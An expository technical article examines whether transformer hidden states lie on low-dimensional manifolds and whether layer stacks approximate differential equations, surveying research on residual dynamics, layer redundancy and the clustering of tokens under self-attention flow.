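# Transformer layers as a discrete dynamical system, and whether hidden states lie on low-dimensional manifolds

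## Layers, hidden states and what it means to lie on a manifold

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It turns text into lists of numbers, revises those lists in a fixed series of layers, and converts the last revision into a prediction of the next piece of text. The intermediate lists are called hidden states. Because each layer adds a correction to the state it receives, researchers have treated the state as a point moving through a space of thousands of dimensions, with the layer number as time. Many papers report that these points stay within a small part of that space, which they call a "low-dimensional manifold". The phrase covers several claims supported by different evidence, and some terminology is needed to distinguish them.

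### From text to a running vector

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds each token's starting vector as a learned row of numbers. The vector's length, d, is 1,024 in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model often used in this literature. Every position in the text has its own vector, and two kinds of block alternately add to it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

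The attention block moves information between positions. For the vector x_i at position i, it scores each position j ≤ i by taking the scaled dot product of a learned projection of x_i with a learned projection of x_j. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one. The block then adds Σ_j a_ij x_j W to x_i, where W is a learned matrix. The block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and sums their outputs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a wider space, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to length d.

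Modern models normalise the hidden state before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which puts the vector on a sphere of radius √d, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction. The block receives only this normalised copy, and its output is added to the original vector, whose length is not fixed. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found that this length grows through the hidden layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. So the hidden states of these models do not lie on a sphere, although theorists often assume they do to make the mathematics tractable, as Rigollet (2026) does in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*.

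Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. This sum is not a linear function of the embedding, because each block's output depends non-linearly on the terms before it. Elhage and colleagues also observe that the stream has no special axes. Apart from the effects of normalisation, the model behaves the same if the stream and the matrices that act on it are rotated to match. This suits the measures of dimension used below, all of which are also unaffected by rotation. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

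### The layer update

Write h_l for the residual stream after l layers. One more layer gives

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),

where f_l(h) = Attn_l(h) + MLP_l(h + Attn_l(h)), with the normalisation tucked inside both blocks. A discrete-time dynamical system needs a set of possible states, a time that advances in whole steps, and a rule that gives the next state from the present one. Here the states are values of the residual stream, the time is l, and the rule is the equation above. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, use exactly this form. What counts as one step is partly a choice. In an earlier paper, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded Llama 3.1 8B before every attention block and every MLP block, so that its 32 layers gave 64 time steps. Whether the steps also approximate a differential equation in continuous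 depth is a further question, which the equation alone does not settle.

Some recent models use hyper-connections, which widen the single stream into several parallel copies that mix at every layer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *mHC*, added a constraint that keeps training stable, and the language model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version with four copies. The layers still form a discrete-time dynamical system, with a state four times as large, but most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes. The manifold in the technique's full name, "manifold-constrained hyper-connections", is a set of mixing matrices and has nothing to do with where hidden states lie.

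Each layer has its own weights, so f_5 and f_6 are different functions. This makes the system non-autonomous, meaning that what happens to a state depends on which layer it has reached. Many standard terms in dynamics assume a single rule repeated forever. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and an attractor is a set that nearby states approach in the long run. In a transformer, a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged may change a lot at layer 6, and the number of layers is finite, so there is no long run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) says that models usually have between 6 and about 100 layers and concludes that notions like the attractor need finite-time versions. An "attractor" over depth can therefore mean, at most, that states moved closer together over some range of layers.

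Because attention mixes positions, the update at one position depends on the vectors at others, so the equation is a complete rule only if h_l stands for the whole-sequence state, the n vectors of an n-token text taken together. Most empirical studies follow only the last-token state, the vector at the final position. This choice is reasonable because only the final position attends to the entire text, the model computes its next-token prediction from that vector, and using it gives one vector per prompt, whatever the prompt's length.

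The last-token state at one layer does not by itself determine the last-token state at the next. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium. The vector they tracked has 1,024 coordinates, while the whole-sequence state has 51,200. Two passages could have the same last-token vector at layer 10 but different ones at layer 11 because their earlier words differ. Sarfati and colleagues therefore fitted a model with a random term, although the network itself is deterministic. The random term represents the effect of the rest of the prompt and the error in their linear approximation of the layers.

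"Trajectory" is ambiguous too. A depth trajectory is the sequence of states at one position from the first layer to the last. Other papers fix the layer and follow the states as the model generates text. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) defines a reasoning trajectory as the final-layer states over successive tokens of a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Farid treats depth, generation and training as separate "clocks", and each tick of the generation clock contains a full pass through the layers. That pass is deterministic given the weights and the text, whereas generation usually draws each token at random and feeds it back in. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that 40 directions hold about half the variance of sentence-by-sentence paths, but this result is about generation and leaves the question about depth open. Below,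 "trajectory" alone means a depth trajectory.

### Manifolds and kinds of dimension

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of the same fixed dimension near every point. The surface of a ball is a manifold of dimension 2. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because no small piece around the crossing looks like a line. A stratified space, which joins pieces of different dimensions, is not one either. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of the surrounding space, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B regardless of where the hidden states lie in it.

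A curve's intrinsic dimension can be smaller than the number of straight directions needed to contain it. In three-dimensional space, the circle (cos t, sin t, 0) has intrinsic dimension 1 because one number, t, locates any point on it, but it needs a plane to contain it, which has two straight directions. The helix (cos t, sin t, ct) also has intrinsic dimension 1, but it needs three straight directions because it climbs as it turns.

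The linear dimension is the number of straight directions in which the data varies. Researchers usually measure it with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variance each one holds. They then count how many directions it takes to reach some share of the total, such as 99%. The result can depend on the cut-off. For example, a helix with ten turns, radius 1 and height 0.245 has only 0.5% of its variance in the vertical direction, so its linear dimension is 2 at a 99% cut-off and 3 at 99.9%. The effective rank needs no cut-off. It is exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j² is the share of the variance in direction i and the σ_i are the singular values of the centred data. It equals k when k directions hold equal shares, and falls as the shares become uneven.

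| Curve | Ambient dimension | Linear dimension (99%) | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Helix, ten turns | 3 | 3 | 2.99 | 1 |
| The same helix, squashed | 3 | 2 | 2.06 | 1 |

Published figures mix these conventions. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, use the 99% cut-off. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) adds the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i² for variances λ_i, which is another soft count. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) apply the effective-rank formula to matrices that describe how disturbances pass through the layers, so a low value there describes the network's sensitivity, not where its states lie. A claim about dimension also needs states from many prompts, because a single trajectory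 through 32 layers has only 33 points, which fit in a flat subspace of 32 dimensions whatever the network does.

Schulte and Rügamer use a precise definition of intrinsic dimension called the pointwise dimension. It is based on the share of all states that fall inside a small ball of radius r around a given state. Doubling r doubles this share on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. If the share scales as r^m as r approaches zero, the dimension at that state is m.

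Taken literally, the definition gives the hidden states of a language model dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer prove this for any countable set, and the states are countable because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts. An intrinsic dimension of ten, say, therefore has to describe how states fill space over some range of distances. The dimension can depend heavily on that range. For example, the turns of the helix lie 0.245 apart, and at any coarser resolution the helix is indistinguishable from the wall of a tube, which has dimension 2.

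### Four claims

The statement that hidden states lie on a low-dimensional manifold can mean any of the following.

1. States at one layer need few straight directions.
2. States lie near a curved manifold of low intrinsic dimension.
3. The layers carry states towards such a set and keep them there.
4. Only the part of a state on that set affects the output.

Papers conflate these claims. For example, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the 256 leading directions at each layer and found that GPT-2's predictions stayed fairly close to the originals. These directions rotate from layer to layer, so they concluded that trajectories follow a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions. They counted straight directions by their effect on the output, so the result bears on claim 1 and partly on claim 4. The curvature comes from the subspace rotating with depth, and doesn't show whether the states at any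 one layer lie on a curved set within that subspace.

Claim 1 does not imply claim 3. Suppose every layer applies the rule (x, y, z) → (x, y, 2z) and every prompt starts with z = 0. The states then lie in the plane z = 0 at every layer, but the plane repels nearby states, so a displacement of 0.001 off it grows to about 1 after ten layers. Observing undisturbed states would not reveal this. The "keep them there" half of claim 3 is nearly trivial, because the whole-sequence states at one layer are by definition the images of those at the previous layer. Testing the rest of the claim requires moving states off the set and tracking what happens to them. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state for one prompt to points on a two-dimensional grid, and they report self-correcting paths with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. This is the right type of evidence,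 but it comes from a narrow test.

Claim 1 also does not imply claim 4, since variance is a poor guide to importance. Let x and y have variance 1 and z have variance 0.0001, and let the output be x + 1,000z. The z direction holds 0.005% of the variance of the states, so any commonly used cut-off discards it, along with 99% of the variation in the output. The reverse occurs in real transformers, where the final normalisation divides out the length of the last state, so differences in length add variance there without changing the prediction.

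Claim 2 can hold even when claim 1 fails completely. For example, the closed loop (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t) has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the single number t locates every point on it. But its variance is equal in all 4,096 directions, so its effective rank is 4,096.

There is some reason to expect trained models to spread out in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so demand for those dimensions should be high. Lee and colleagues measured linear and intrinsic dimension on last-token states, using 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar and samples of ordinary text. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the stream, reaching the order of 1,000, while the estimated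 intrinsic dimension stayed around 10 at every width. The intrinsic estimate is less reliable because it comes from distances between nearest neighbours, and Schulte and Rügamer show that such estimators fall further below the true dimension as it rises. Claim 1 fails in these models at a 99% cut-off regardless of this estimate.

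## Whether a stack of layers approximates a differential equation

The layer update h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l) has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. Every network with residual connections has this form, trained or untrained, so the form is not evidence that the layers follow a smooth flow. If they did, the theory of differential equations would apply to transformers. For example, two whole-sequence states that start out different could never become equal.

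### Euler's method and the residual update

A differential equation dh/dt = F(h, t) gives the velocity of a point at every place and time. Euler's method treats the velocity as constant for a short time Δt, moves the point in a straight line, and then computes the velocity afresh:

h(t + Δt) ≈ h(t) + Δt · F(h(t), t).

Euler's method with Δt = 1 and F(h, l) = f_l(h) gives the layer update h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l). Whether a stack of these layers approximates a differential equation depends on how the updates scale with the number of layers, L. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1 and follows the rule h_{l+1} = h_l + h_l/L. Each layer is then an Euler step of length 1/L for the equation dh/dt = h, whose solution at t = 1 is e, or about 2.72. Four layers give 2.44, 32 layers give 2.68, and the result approaches e as L grows. Without the factor 1/L, each layer doubles the state,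 so four layers give 16, 32 layers give about 4.3 billion, and the result does not converge as L grows.

The analogy with a differential equation therefore requires each layer's update to be small, shrinking roughly as 1/L as the number of layers L grows. It also requires f_l to vary smoothly with depth, so that neighbouring layers compute nearly the same function. Without such conditions, writing a layer as its input plus an update doesn't make the network resemble a differential equation, because any function g can be written that way, as g(h) = h + (g(h) − h).

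Weinan E (2017) described deep networks as dynamical systems in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, used this view to design networks in which signals neither explode nor die out. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the fixed layers with a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which a trained network outputs the velocity dh/dt and a standard solver computes the path, taking as many steps as the required accuracy demands. On images of handwritten digits, a network with a neural ODE in place of six residual blocks had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the original, and used about a third as many parameters. This shows that a network built as a differential equation can learn well, but not that ordinary residual networks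 approximate differential equations. Lu and colleagues (2019) applied the dynamical view to transformers in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, treating tokens as particles that interact through attention.

### What the error depends on

How far can a residual network stray from the matching differential equation? Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, answer this for networks with an explicit small step, h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)/L. They fill the gaps between layers with a velocity field φ(h, s), where s runs from 0 to 1 and φ equals f_l at s = l/L. They then prove that the state after l layers lies within

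C(e^K − 1) / (2KL)

of the exact solution at s = l/L. Here K limits how fast φ changes as h moves, and C is the largest acceleration that the flow can give a state. In the single-number example K = 1 and C = e, so the bound at 32 layers is 0.073, while the true error is 0.041.

Because L is in the denominator, the error bound approaches zero in very deep networks only if C grows more slowly than L. Between one layer and the next, φ changes from f_l to f_{l+1} in a time of 1/L, so it changes at a rate of L(f_{l+1} − f_l). If neighbouring layers differ by the same amount however deep the network is, C grows in proportion to L and the bound stops shrinking.

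Sander and colleagues give an example with an error that does not shrink as layers are added. The layers' weights alternate between +1 and −1, and f_l is the square of the weight. Every layer then adds 1/L, so the whole network moves the state by 1. If a flow interpolates the weights linearly, the weight passes through zero, where it adds nothing, and the flow moves the state by only 1/3. The error is 2/3 at any depth. A flow that interpolates the layers' outputs would be exact, because all the outputs are equal. The differential equation that corresponds to a network therefore depends on how one interpolates between its layers.

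One option is to leave the velocity discontinuous. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) does this by holding each layer's parameters fixed over its own interval of depth and letting them jump at the boundaries. For a simplified transformer with step size ε and bounded, smooth blocks, it proves that the hidden states stay within a constant times ε of the resulting flow. The proof does not require neighbouring layers to be similar, but the equation has as many separate pieces as the network has layers, so it is hardly simpler than the network. A second paper by Huan and Yuan, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026), proves that increasingly deep transformers approach a single flow if their layer parameters converge to a fixed function of depth. It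 assumes this convergence and does not show that training produces it.

Trained networks can also have trajectories that cross, which no smooth flow allows. Sander and colleagues found such crossings in a 300-layer residual network they trained on a simple function. In a language model, crossing last-token trajectories would not be evidence against a flow, because the last token's state is only part of the state of the whole sequence.

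### What training does to neighbouring layers

In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained residual networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and found that how the weights varied from layer to layer depended on the architecture.

Networks with the smooth activation function tanh came closest to the textbook picture. After rescaling, their weights followed a smooth function of depth, and the hidden states of such networks converge to the solution of a differential equation, though not the one in the neural ODE literature. On synthetic data, the factor multiplying each update shrank as about L^−0.7 and the weights inside the tanh as about L^−0.3. The input to the tanh therefore tends to zero as networks get deeper. Since tanh(x) is almost equal to x near zero, the limiting equation is linear, dh/dt = A(t)h + b(t).

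ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, is not smooth at zero. In networks with this activation, the weights had a smooth trend plus a jagged part that added up over the layers like a random walk. The matching limit is a stochastic differential equation, in which the state receives random kicks as well as a steady push. The trained weights are fixed, so the randomness here describes how irregularly they change from layer to layer, whereas the random term that Sarfati and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 has a different source. Removing the jagged part raised the training loss about tenfold. Cohen and colleagues prove the stochastic limit only for smooth activations, so applying it to ReLU is an extrapolation.

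The third case was convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. These were the closest of the three to networks used in practice, and neither type of equation described them. The largest weights barely shrank as the networks got deeper, which suggested that a few layers keep large weights however many layers there are.

Training can preserve a smooth flow if the network starts as one. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for L-layer networks with a factor of 1/L on each update, a smooth activation function, and initial weights that vary smoothly with depth. The simplest such initialization uses the same random matrix in every layer. Neighbouring layers then receive nearly the same state and nearly the same gradient, so training changes their weights in nearly the same way. For any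 fixed training time, their weights stay within a constant times 1/L of each other, though the bound on that constant grows exponentially with training time. To cover unlimited training, the proof requires the network's width to grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples, and the target outputs to be small.

Marion and colleagues then trained convolutional networks with the 1/L factor on CIFAR-10 and judged by eye whether the weights varied smoothly from layer to layer. GELU, which appears in the table, is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

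| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

The network that kept its flow was the least accurate of the four. Marion and colleagues note that their theorem extends to a version of the transformer with bounded sensitivity to its input. The theorem still does not cover ordinary language models, because they usually start from independent random weights and have no 1/L factor. Their layers might still vary smoothly, but this has to be measured.

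### How language models use their middle layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements. It compares three accounts of what depth is for. In "compositional assembly", layers build successively higher levels of abstraction, perhaps from syntax to meaning to reasoning. In "procedural assembly", layers are discrete steps along a smooth path, as in a neural ODE. In "ensemble averaging", many layers make similar but noisy contributions to the same overall change, and their errors partly cancel.

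The researchers first measured the angle between a token's hidden state before and after each layer. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. The layers in between turned it by about 26 degrees each, and did so evenly for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining 0.4% stopped changing early, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller turns, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

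This is hard to reconcile with compositional assembly for most of the network. If each layer added a level of abstraction, the processing of easy tokens should finish in early layers, and a deeper model should repeat the early layers of a shallower one before adding new levels. Small, even updates that shrink with depth are consistent with both of the other accounts, and they meet half of the condition for approximating a differential equation.

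The approximation also depends on smoothness. On a smooth path with many steps, each step points in nearly the same direction as the one before. Liu and colleagues found a large angle between successive updates, so neighbouring updates had little direction in common. The pattern also held in Qwen-2.5 and OPT models, although the last few layers in OPT seemed to behave differently.

Independent errors that average out over depth can produce such angles. Suppose layer l of L adds (m + e_l)/L, where m is a vector common to all layers and the errors e_l are independent and three times as long as m. In a space of many dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular to m and to each other, so successive updates meet at about 84 degrees. In a stack of 32 layers, the common parts add up to m, while the errors add up to about half its length. With 128 layers, the errors add up to about a quarter.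 The path turns sharply at every layer but drifts steadily in the direction of m. A depth trajectory can therefore look smooth over many layers even when its individual steps are not Euler steps of a smooth flow.

The two accounts also predict different losses, where loss is the quantity that training minimises. Near the best possible output, the loss rises with the square of the error in the final state. Under averaging, each of L layers contributes an independent error of about 1/L, so the total error is about 1/√L and the extra loss is about 1/L. An Euler step along a smooth path has an error of about 1/L². If these errors are independent, they add up to about 1/L^1.5, and the extra loss is about 1/L³. If they all point the same way, the extra loss is about 1/L².

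Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent in real models by reanalysing published results from the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained in many sizes. They fitted the loss as a constant plus separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data. Over 203 data points, the depth term fell as L to the power −1.2, with a standard error of 0.3. When they left the unusual first and last layers out of the count, the exponent was −1.1 ± 0.2. Both results are close to the prediction from averaging and far from 1/L³.

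The exponent alone does not show whether a stack of layers approximates a differential equation. In a controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues built teacher networks with 128 layers and trained student networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate them. When the teacher's layers all had independent weights, the student's extra loss fell as about 1/L. When the layers all shared the same weights, so that the teacher followed a smooth path, the loss eventually fell as about 1/L³. But it fell as only 1/L early in training, and also when the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, which slowed learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training and set it aside because they are interested in converged models. But next-word predictions are often sharply peaked too, so an exponent near 1 in language models might come from smooth dynamics that training has not finished fitting.

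The angles between updates are better evidence against a smooth flow because they do not depend on a fitted curve. Student networks trained on teachers with independent weights showed the same pattern of small, even and nearly perpendicular updates. However, these toy networks had no attention, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern.

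Averaging may also occur only within parts of the stack. Liu and colleagues corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location, then restored one hidden state at a time in Pythia-12b to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Those states fell into two groups, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers average within such groups while the groups have different functions, a weaker form of composition.

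### Deleting and swapping layers

If depth behaves like time, the order of the layers should matter. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia models on text from the Pile, a large public collection. Without retraining the models, they deleted each layer in turn and, in separate tests, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted or moved, which ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, a swap did less harm than a deletion.

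*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Image networks had already shown this tolerance, but only when they had residual connections.

Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swaps as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Small updates would also explain it. Suppose that two neighbouring layers multiply the state by I + A/L and I + B/L, where I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. Deleting the first changes the result by about A/L, whereas swapping them changes it by (AB − BA)/L². With 32 layers and matrices of ordinary size, the deletion causes a change of order 1/32 and the swap a change of order 1/1,000. If each layer makes only a small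 change, a swap will therefore affect the result less than a deletion, even when the layers do not commute.

So swapping neighbouring layers cannot distinguish a smooth flow from an ensemble, because it should do little damage in either case. Swapping a group of early layers with a group of late ones would be more informative, because it should change the output substantially in a flow whose velocity changes with depth but hardly at all in a pure ensemble.

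The sensitivity of the first and last layers is evidence against a uniform ensemble. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages: the earliest layers combine word fragments into words and names, the next build features, later ones turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last layer removes features that add noise. Liu and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025, including *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by Csordás, Manning and Potts, as finding that many layers are redundant or make only incremental changes.

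### Replacing the Euler step with a better solver

A true differential equation has the same solution whichever accurate solver one uses. Jemley (2026) tested for this property in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* by building a six-layer transformer with a neural ODE in place of two middle layers and training it with four Euler steps. Switching to a high-precision solver changed the trajectory by only 0.068%. The model had learned to multiply its velocity by 0.065, which helps explain the close agreement, since Euler's method is accurate when the steps are that small. Because the model was built as a differential equation, the result does not show whether ordinary transformers approximate one.

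Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, converted the pretrained 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 into a model called Continuum-LM. In Qwen3, each attention or MLP block F adds F(h) to the hidden state h once. In Continuum-LM, the block instead gives the velocity in an equation dh/dt = F(h), which a solver follows from t = 0 to t = 1. The solver is a Runge–Kutta method, one of a family that improves on Euler's method by evaluating the velocity at intermediate points. It takes two steps of length 1/2. In each step, it evaluates F at the current state to make a trial move to the midpoint, then evaluates F there and uses that value for the full step. Every block therefore runs four times with the same weights.

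Conversion leaves a block's output almost unchanged only if F varies little along the solver's path. For F(h) = h/32 and a starting value of 1, the original update gives 1.0313 and the new solver gives 1.0317. For F(h) = h and the same starting value, the original update gives 2 and the new solver gives 2.64. A pretrained model whose blocks resembled the second case would compute something quite different after conversion.

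After the conversion, Fan and colleagues trained all the parameters for another 100,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens of general text. They then fine-tuned small added matrices on each of eight scientific tasks, such as predicting the products of chemical reactions. Averaged over the tasks, the smaller Continuum-LM gave exactly the right answer 17.83% of the time, compared with 10.06% for Qwen3-0.6B after the same fine-tuning. For the larger models, the figures were 24.33% and 13.37%.

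These comparisons test several changes at once, because the plain Qwen3 models run each block only once and Fan and colleagues describe no extra general training for them. A looped version of Qwen3-0.6B is a fairer comparison because it reuses its blocks without treating them as a differential equation.

| Model (0.6 billion parameters) | Further general training | Runs per block | Mean accuracy |
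|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | None described | 1 | 10.06% |
| Looped Qwen3 | Same text as Continuum-LM | 4 | 12.04% |
| Continuum-LM | About 20 billion tokens | 4 | 17.83% |

The gap of 5.79 points between the last two rows is good evidence that the Runge–Kutta arrangement makes better use of repeated computation than this kind of loop, at least on these tasks. It doesn't show that Qwen3 was approximating a differential equation before the conversion, because training adjusted every weight to suit the new solver and could have repaired whatever the conversion broke over its 100,000 steps. The solver may also have had an advantage over the loop at the start of training, since the total change it makes to the hidden state in each block stays closer to what the original weights produced.

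Fan and colleagues convert every attention and MLP block into its own equation, and say that the result is not a single neural ODE. Even if the converted model matched the original perfectly, this would show only that each block acts like a short flow. It would not show whether one block's flow leads smoothly into the next.

A direct test would convert Qwen3 without changing its weights, then compare its predictions with the original's as the solver takes smaller steps. Fan and colleagues came closest to this when, before any retraining, they multiplied the weights of one layer at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The converted model usually predicted text best with a factor near 1, so the pretrained weights were a sensible starting point. But this check compares converted models only with one another, so it does not measure how much conversion changed Qwen3's predictions.

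## What simplified models of attention prove about tokens clustering

Mathematicians have proved where the tokens of a text go as depth increases in simplified transformers that follow a differential equation, though trained transformers may not follow one. In most of these models, the tokens gather into a few clusters and eventually into one. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) associates this clustering with dimensionality reduction, so the theorems may explain why hidden states might lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

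### The self-attention flow

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, set out the standard model, which Rigollet also uses. It has n tokens. Each is a vector x_i of length 1, and so a point on a sphere in d-dimensional space. Time t stands for depth, and the tokens move according to

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j a_ij x_j), where a_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k).

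The a_ij are the attention weights. The dot product x_i·x_j is the cosine of the angle between tokens i and j, so a token gives more weight to tokens that point in nearly its own direction. Increasing β strengthens this effect. At β = 0 every token gets the same weight, and at large β a token attends almost entirely to itself and its closest neighbours. The operator P_i(y) = y − (x_i·y)x_i removes the part of the sum that points along x_i. It keeps the tokens on the sphere and represents normalisation in the model.

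The model has no MLP blocks and only one attention head. A real head learns query and key matrices (Q and K) to compare tokens and a value matrix (V) to transform what it passes on, but in this model all three are the identity at every depth. The model also has no causal mask, so early tokens attend to later ones, and token order makes no difference. An earlier model, in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), omitted normalisation as well, and its tokens clustered towards the corners of polytopes or towards hyperplanes.

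### Two tokens on a circle

Take two tokens on a circle, at an angle θ to each other, with β = 0. Each token gives half its weight to itself, and P_i removes that half because it points along the token's own direction. The other half pulls it sideways with speed ½ sin θ. Both tokens move, so the angle obeys

dθ/dt = −sin θ.

An angle of 90 degrees between two tokens shrinks to about 40 degrees by t = 1, 15 degrees by t = 2 and 6 degrees by t = 3. Two exactly opposite tokens stay where they are, since sin 180° = 0, but the slightest disturbance makes them move towards each other.

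With a larger β, each token attends mostly to itself until the other is close. The equation becomes

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))).

The angle between the tokens takes 1 unit of time to shrink from 90 to 40 degrees at β = 0, about 7.7 units at β = 4 and about 460 at β = 9. The last few degrees close at nearly the same rate for every β, because cos θ is then close to 1. These results depend on the softmax normalization. Rigollet also describes a variant that divides by n instead of by the softmax sum, which is popular because it is easier to analyse. In that variant, a larger β makes nearby tokens merge faster, at a rate proportional to e^β.

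### Why the tokens end up together

The main theorem is that, in three or more dimensions and for any β ≥ 0, any number of tokens will converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as an exactly opposite pair, have zero volume among all possible starts. Geshkovski and colleagues credit the result to earlier work on synchronisation. The original proof fails on the circle, but Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao have since found one that works there.

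The proof uses an energy that rises as tokens come together:

E = (1/2β) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i·x_j).

The flow follows the steepest ascent of this energy if distances are weighted by each token's softmax denominator. Because the energy is an analytic function on a bounded space, every path converges to a critical point, where the slope is zero. The energy is highest when all tokens are in one place. At any other critical point, moving every token slightly in some shared direction brings them closer together and raises the energy. For example, two tokens at the north and south poles get closer if both move toward the same point on the equator. These other critical points are therefore not local maxima, and a general theorem about such flows shows that only a set of starting positions with zero volume can lead to them.

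This doesn't establish how fast the tokens converge. But if they all start in one hemisphere, their distance from the final point shrinks at least as fast as Ce^(−λt) for some positive C and λ. They converge because the token farthest from the hemisphere's centre is pulled only toward tokens at least as close to the centre, so it can't move farther away. This argument requires only positive attention weights, so it also holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. Randomly placed tokens share a hemisphere with probability 1 if there are no more tokens than dimensions, and with probability ½ if there are twice as many. A thousand random tokens in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would therefore share one. But λ can be exponentially small in β, so convergence may still be very slow.

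### Clusters that last

That slowness allows several clusters to survive for a long time, a behaviour called metastability. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved it for tokens that start in a few small, well-separated caps on the sphere. A token belongs to a cap if its cosine with the cap's centre is at least 1 − ε. Let α be the largest cosine between tokens in different caps, after doubling ε to leave some room for movement. The tokens then stay in their enlarged caps until at least

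T = (ε/n) exp((1 − α)β),

and well before that time the tokens within each cap have become almost identical. The caps count as well separated if 1 − α − 8ε − (1/β) ln(2n²/ε) is positive.

In a simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, two clusters formed by about t = 9 and lasted until about t = 356. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because even with clusters on opposite sides of the circle, no choice of ε makes the separation condition positive for five tokens at β = 4. Long-lived clusters therefore also occur in cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

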